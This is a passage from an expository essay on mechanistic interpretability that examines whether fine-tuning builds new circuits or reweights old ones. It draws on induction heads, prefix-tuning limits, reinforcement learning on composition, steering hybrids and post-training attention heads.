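If the head copies whatever it attends to, the model with the weak link promotes "Mr" as the next word, while the model with the strong link promotes "Dursley". The strong link lets the model find what followed a word last time and repeat it. Elhage and colleagues call a head that does this an induction head. It works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. This behaviour needs both heads, because the previous-token head only records a neighbour and the matching head only finds repeats.

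Fine-tuning could produce the whole change by multiplying the previous-token head's output weights by 8. The matching head's attention would visibly change even though its own weights stayed the same.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) show that links between heads in GPT-2 small carry signals that affect the model's behaviour. They split each head's W_OV into 64 parts that each write in a single direction. Each head that steers L9H9 away from the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task connected to L9H9 mostly through one or two of these parts. Deleting the most strongly connected part usually reduced L9H9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. Scaling a single part could switch which name L9H9 avoided. On a list-recall task, interventions based on these links often raised accuracy by over 20%.

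This is good evidence that a narrow change to a link can redirect a later head. It is less direct evidence about the induction example, because Merullo and colleagues found such simple channels for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition.

### Is the copying circuit new?

One can reasonably argue that the circuit is old and that fine-tuning only strengthened an edge. Both heads existed before fine-tuning, and so did the edge between them, since "Dursley" scored 1 in the example even with the weak link. The previous-token head still records the previous token, and the matching head still matches and copies.

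The circuit can be considered new because its algorithm is different. The base model repeated the word it had just seen, while the fine-tuned model repeats the word that followed that word last time. The matching head's role has also changed if it is defined by what the head matches, which is now mostly the token before each position. In GPT-2, fine-tuning strengthened copying that the backup head L10H10 already did weakly, whereas in this example the base model may show no recognisable trace of the final behaviour.

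Whether there is a trace depends on how strong the link was before training. Suppose full attention to a word adds 5 to its logit. With the weak link, the matching head adds 0.005 × 5, or about 0.03, to the logit of "Dursley", and the link accounts for only part of that. An effect this small might be detectable with a large enough sample of prompts, so the circuit could pass the test for the strong form of the amplification claim.

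But many pairs of unrelated heads would pass too, because some links will weakly promote any given behaviour by chance. A fairer test would compare the link with those between other pairs of heads in the same base model. If it already stood out, "amplified" would be a fair description. Otherwise, it seems more accurate to say that fine-tuning made a new circuit from old parts.

Elhage and colleagues propose a measure that includes this kind of baseline. Their composition score for keys is

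‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape. The score measures how well the two heads' directions line up, not how strongly they act. Multiplying W_OV by 8 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the score wouldn't change at all in the "Dursley" example. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues also found that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs until they split the matrices into parts. A comparison of base and fine-tuned links should therefore report strength as well as alignment.

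Seeing the same behaviour in both models wouldn't show that the circuit is pre-existing, because an induction head can be built in more than one way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a version in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes that copy's position to the induction head, which shifts the position forward by one and attends there. Fine-tuning could replace one version with another without changing which words the model copies.

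### What a prompt or prefix cannot change

Some limits on reweighting come from the architecture. No change in weights lets a head read the output of a later layer, so an attention-only model with one layer can't have an induction head. A single head is also limited in what it can distinguish. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a one-layer head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and correcting this takes another component.

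Other limits depend on which numbers training may change. Prefix-tuning freezes all the model's weights and learns vectors that sit before the text at every attention layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove exactly what such a prefix can do to a single head. Let A_ij be the attention that token i gives to token j of the text without a prefix, and a_i the attention it gives to a prefix of one vector, s. If the text's vectors entering the head stay the same, then

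attention to token j with the prefix = (1 − a_i) A_ij

If t_i is the head's output without the prefix and W_V is its value matrix (which here includes the output weights), then

output with the prefix = (1 − a_i) t_i + a_i W_V s

Suppose a head divides its attention between three words in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The ratios are the same, and no prefix can make this head attend more to the third word than to either of the others. The prefix can only scale down the head's old output and add a multiple of one fixed vector. With n prefix vectors, the added vector lies in a space of at most n dimensions.

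An ordinary text prompt has the same limit at the first attention layer. Deeper layers receive vectors that the prompt has already altered, so their attention can change. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. If c is W_V s and H is the second layer's matching matrix, the new score before the softmax is, up to a constant factor,

(1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) t_i · H t_j + a_j(1 − a_i) t_i · H c + a_i(1 − a_j) c · H t_j + a_i a_j c · H c

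Only the t_i · H t_j part compares the content of two tokens, and the prefix can scale it down but not replace H. In this simplified network, a prefix could make the second layer favour certain words, but it couldn't give that layer a new way of matching one word to another.

Petrov and colleagues used small models to compare full fine-tuning with learning a prefix, which leaves the weights unchanged. They trained a transformer with one head to sort digits in ascending order, and it got 91% of the sequences right. After full fine-tuning, it sorted 85% correctly in descending order. With a learned prefix instead of fine-tuning, it got none right, because the head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix couldn't reverse that order. They also trained a model on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) without indicating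 which one it should do. A learned prefix could then make it do any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

### Weight changes that escape the limit

Fine-tuning can overcome this limit by changing the query or key weights, which replaces H with a different matrix. Changing the value or output weights also helps, because the change in what a head writes can then vary from word to word. The previous-token head in the "Dursley" example needed only larger output weights.

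Changing only the MLP layers can also produce new behaviour. Petrov and colleagues trained a model to replace each number in a list with the count of how often it appears, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A rank-1 LoRA on the MLP layers alone reached 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%. The changed MLP layers can alter the vectors that later attention heads compare, even though the heads' own weights stay the same.

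The shift adapters of Gröger and colleagues, which add one constant vector b after each layer, fall in between. A head that reads the shifted vectors computes

(x_i + b) · H (x_j + b) = x_i · H x_j + x_i · H b + b · H x_j + b · H b

The b · H x_j term can change which words attract attention, but the comparison x_i · H x_j stays the same. In a network with MLP layers, the shift b can also switch neurons on or off, so the full model can change in more ways than this equation allows.

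A behaviour that a prompt can produce is not necessarily already in the model. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove that, for suitable weights, prefixing a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with their earlier result because the construction doesn't need to change attention within the text. Hsu and Lai go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) by using a single attention layer with random weights. Their soft prompt (a sequence of learned vectors in place of words) makes the layer average stored values, weighted by how similar the input is to each stored point. This lets the layer approximate a very broad class of smooth functions, with the function supplied by the prompt.

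The single-head limit also doesn't explain every failure of prefix-tuning. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in deep language models but still performed poorly. They attribute this to a trade-off in which a long prefix outweighs the input and a short one has little effect on a long input.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, identify a different limit of prompting. They trained small models to predict flips of coins whose bias, the probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1. A soft prompt, here a prefix of six tuned vectors, made the models predict optimally for a coin with a bias of 20%. But no prefix was optimal when the coin was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, and lengthening the prefix to 25 vectors didn't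 help. An ideal predictor treats a prompt as evidence, and more evidence concentrates its belief around one bias instead of splitting it between two. Full fine-tuning succeeded on this two-bias task, as did LoRA in the transformer.

Failing to find a prompt is also weak evidence that none exists, because a researcher who tries a few dozen prompts on a base model can easily miss one that works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a text prompt of reasonable length can bring a model's loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. They also prove that, for certain sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers.

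### Gradual changes and sudden results

A model's probabilities are a continuous function of its weights, so they can change steeply but can't jump. An accuracy score can jump, though, when the most probable answer changes. A small change in weights can therefore change behaviour abruptly without creating a new circuit.

The competing circuits are the simplest example of this. Suppose a researcher applies a growing fraction α of the fine-tuning update, so that the right answer's push is 2.0 + 0.6α. The push grows steadily, but the model keeps giving the wrong answer until α reaches 0.83, then switches to the right one. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the last sixth of the update built the ability.

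Sudden improvement can also accompany a circuit that is new. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides induction into five computations, from attending to the previous token to copying the answer, and groups them into three subcircuits. It attributes the abrupt appearance of induction heads during training to the interaction of these subcircuits. Suppose the behaviour's strength is the product of three parts that grow steadily and together. The behaviour is at 12.5% when each part is at half strength and at 51% when each is at 80%, so most of it appears late.

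The shape of the accuracy curve is therefore a poor way to tell the two cases apart. Researchers would learn more by tracking internal quantities along the same path: each circuit's effect on the answer, the attention weights, the reliability of a single step and the strength of the link. In the "Dursley" example, attention to "Dursley" would overtake attention to "Mr" about 71% of the way through a steady increase in the link's strength.

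## When new behaviour is evidence of a new mechanism

A sudden gain in accuracy can come from an old circuit or a new one, so anyone who says that fine-tuning taught a model something new should say what the new thing is. It could be:

- an output, meaning text that the base model has never produced when sampled
- a solved task, meaning one on which the base model did no better than guessing
- an algorithm, meaning steps, or a way of combining them, that the base model didn't use
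- an internal representation, meaning information that the base model didn't carry in any form its later layers could use

An item on this list can be new even if everything below it is old.

### New text, more mistakes

A new output is the easiest kind of novelty to show and the least informative. Almost any long answer is text that no model has written before, so only a kind of output, such as a style of reasoning, can meaningfully be called new. Sampling the base model can only put an upper bound on how probable that kind of output was. If its probability is p, the chance that it appears in none of n samples is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.003 this is about 5%, so an output that never appears in a thousand samples could still have a probability of up to roughly 0.3%.

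Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model for mathematics on long worked solutions. The model picked up the solutions' style ("Okay, so I need to find..."), but it newly failed more problems than it newly solved. On one competition problem, the original model correctly answered 540. The fine-tuned model also reached 540, then wrote "But wait", rechecked its arithmetic and ended with a wrong answer.

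### Two-step arithmetic

A model can solve a new task without a new algorithm if fine-tuning only makes each step more reliable, as in the long chains of steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues report a possible real example. They asked Pythia-1.4B for only the final answer to problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45". Its accuracy was 0.9% before fine-tuning and between 59.6% and 67.2% afterwards, depending on the LoRA settings.

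To test whether the model was reusing old parts, its circuit for addition and subtraction was merged with its circuit for multiplication and division. The table gives the number of top-ranked edges that two circuits share.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged circuit and two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
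| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

They conclude that the merged circuit approximates the one for the two-step task. The overlap is the highest of the three, but more than half of the top 1,000 edges differ. The controls also compare single circuits, while the merged circuit combines two, so a better control would merge the circuits for two unrelated tasks.

A bigger problem is that, in both published examples, the corrupted prompt changes only the last number, as when (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. The subtraction is the same in both prompts, so edges that only carry out the subtraction get a score of zero. The two-step circuit may therefore mostly reflect the multiplication or division step.

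The base model's failures on two-step problems seem to come from more than its errors on the separate steps. Its accuracy on the two kinds of step alone was 47% and 40%, so if it could do one step and then the other, it should have solved about 19% of the two-step problems (0.47 × 0.40). It solved 0.9%. The numbers in the one-step and two-step problems may not be equally hard, but the gap is large. Fine-tuning probably had to connect the steps, much as the copying example needed a stronger link between two existing heads. Whether that counts as a new algorithm depends on whether "algorithm" means the operations or the way the model combines them.

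### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment around this distinction. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

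In a second stage, the model trained on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), still without the functions' definitions. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one and tested on combinations from the other. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions.

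| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | about 30% |

Greater reliability on individual steps can't explain this. The model in the first row got about 90% of single-function problems right, so if it could chain functions, it should have solved around 81% of the two-function problems.

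The model's written reasoning shows that, on three-function problems, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its responses and misunderstood it in over a third. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles, and 35% when it had also been trained with reinforcement learning on nested string functions.

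Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability already existed but was rare before training, by giving each model many attempts at each problem. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk as attempts increased.

This is good evidence that the model solves a new task and, judging by the written steps, that it combines functions in a new way. It is weaker evidence that the original Llama lacked the ability. Llama's training data presumably included a lot of code with nested calls. The first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 solutions to problems with no nesting, which may have trained it to ignore nesting. In that case, reinforcement learning partly restored an old ability. More samples from the same kind of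 prompt can't rule this out. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would be more informative.

### Where the combining comes from

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning alone can teach composition. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but that models could seldom combine them. Yuan and colleagues reply that training on separate skills does not reward a model for combining them. The results in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) fit that reply. Training on single skills was often not enough for the combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improved the single skills.

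*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the string experiment. Its models solved chains of algebra problems, and reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, even though the models already had the separate skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise conclude from program-writing tasks that supervised examples give models the ability to compose and that reinforcement learning does not increase the depth of composition.

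One possible explanation is how often the model succeeds before training. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem and discarded problems where every attempt failed, since these give no signal about what to reinforce. At least one of 16 attempts succeeds on 56% of problems if the success rate is 5%, but on only 1.6% if it is 0.1%. The model may have solved two-function problems often enough to learn from them, while chains of three to five parts may have been too hard. If so, reinforcement learning can build a reliable procedure that the model lacked, but it needs occasional successes to start from.

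The best evidence for a new algorithm comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained and could check every step the model wrote. Reinforcement learning first made the simple replacements more reliable. The model then began to merge several replacements into one valid step and to reuse these shortcuts on other problems. It solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but many of them were invalid.

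These shortcuts are new as written procedures. The study's abstract says the base model supplies "weak procedural ingredients", but this description does not show how much changed inside the network.

### Old directions, new timing

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids in which a reasoning model determines when to steer its base model. Each hybrid uses 5 to 15 vectors. At each step, both models predict the next token. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model.

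Three of their pairs start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they are the fairest comparison. All three reasoning models score about 96% to 98% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 61% for the base model.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap closed, school maths | Gap closed, MATH500 | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | about 12% |
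| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of a stronger model | 32% | 15% | about 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 22% to 29% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning uses a new algorithm built largely on old representations. The base model's later layers can already respond to directions that produce the various reasoning steps, and training mostly changes when each step happens. The backtracking direction, which induced backtracking in the distilled model but not in its base model, is a smaller example of old information put to a new use.

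The results behind the 76% average across the four reinforcement-learning pairs vary a good deal. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrids closed 83% to 107% of the gap for the two smallest models but only 49% to 60% for the two largest. Close to half of the larger models' gains on these problems is therefore still unexplained.

The vectors are also trained, so they don't show that the base model ever used these directions by itself. Steering only a few tokens doesn't rule out that the reasoning model is feeding in answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it does. In a 500-token solution with 6% of tokens steered, a choice among 15 vectors at each of 30 points could carry up to 30 × log₂15, or about 117 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits.

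Their controls are more convincing. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, but choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse. The distilled hybrids also received more steering and gained much less from it, which would be odd if steering mainly passed on answers.

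The low figures for distillation are weaker evidence of new representations, because a distilled model imitates another model's style as well as its reasoning, and the vectors have to reproduce both.

### Heads that appear after training

Park and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting "novel, functionally specialized attention heads" after post-training. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning added many such heads. About half appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most remained to the end. Reinforcement learning added few, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated.

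An emergent head is one that already existed in the base model and joined the circuit during fine-tuning. The fact that it joined doesn't show what it computes or whether its representation is new.

The comparison also changes the text along with the model. The original model's circuit came from prompts that included the opening of its own answers, such as "We'll use Python to help us", while the trained model's circuit came from prompts that included openings like "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that responds to the second kind of text could count as emergent even if training had not changed it. In the same study, Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without explicit reasoning, depending on the prompt. They found many heads that were active only when reasoning was switched on, even though the weights were the same in both cases.

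The distilled models were not fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, which Park and colleagues used as the original model. Venhoff and colleagues instead pair the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with the version that had no instruction tuning.

Ablation doesn't settle the matter. The table shows accuracy after setting 5 to 10 heads to zero in the distilled models.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
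|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

The fall from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME is one problem, since the test has 30 problems a year. In the smaller model, removing the old heads did more damage than removing the emergent ones on two of the four tests. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads improved three scores. Removing about ten emergent heads from a model that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves often cut its scores to near zero, so it depended on them. But removing heads found with trivia questions cut every score of the 1.5B distilled model to zero, so a collapse in scores doesn't show that the removed heads are specific to reasoning.

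### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly don't contradict each other. Both find that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. They also measure different things, since a head can join a circuit and still write in a direction that the base model's later layers already read. Even a new rule for when to check a calculation might need extra heads.

A result from Park and colleagues may conflict with this. When they applied reinforcement learning to a small Llama model, many more heads emerged after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the model was weaker at mathematics to begin with. All four of Venhoff and colleagues' reinforcement-learning pairs were Qwen models. If Venhoff and colleagues' method closed much less of the gap between base and fine-tuned models for a Llama model trained the same way, the contrast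 between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning would depend on what the base model could already do as well as on the training method.

### Testing a claim of novelty

These cases suggest that anyone who claims that fine-tuning produced something new should say at what level it is new, then show that the base model lacks it at that level under every input format tried. The formats should include plain text, chat, worked examples and text generated by the fine-tuned model.

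| Claimed to be new | Evidence that the base model lacks it | What may still be old |
|---|---|---|
| Output | It never appears in a stated number of samples | The ability to solve the task |
| Solved task | Accuracy stays at the guessing rate, even with the best prompt | Each step and the way of combining them |
| Algorithm | Changing an intermediate result doesn't change the answer as the algorithm predicts | The representations it works on |
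| Representation | No direction carries the information in a form that later layers can use | The components that write and read it |

A claim that a mechanism is new can only be as strong as the search for it in the base model. Testing one more prompt format can change the conclusion, as plain text did for hint-following in the Llama base model.

For two-step arithmetic, the obvious extra format to test lets Pythia write down the result of the subtraction before multiplying. If the base model then solved close to 19% of the problems, it could already do both steps in order, and fine-tuning would have taught it to do them without writing down the intermediate result. To find out how the fine-tuned model does this, researchers could take its activations for 61 − 45 and patch them into its run on (70 − 45) × 45. If the answer changed from 1,125 to 720, the model would be computing the difference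 and using it in the multiplication. The same patch in the base model would show whether the two steps were already connected in this way.
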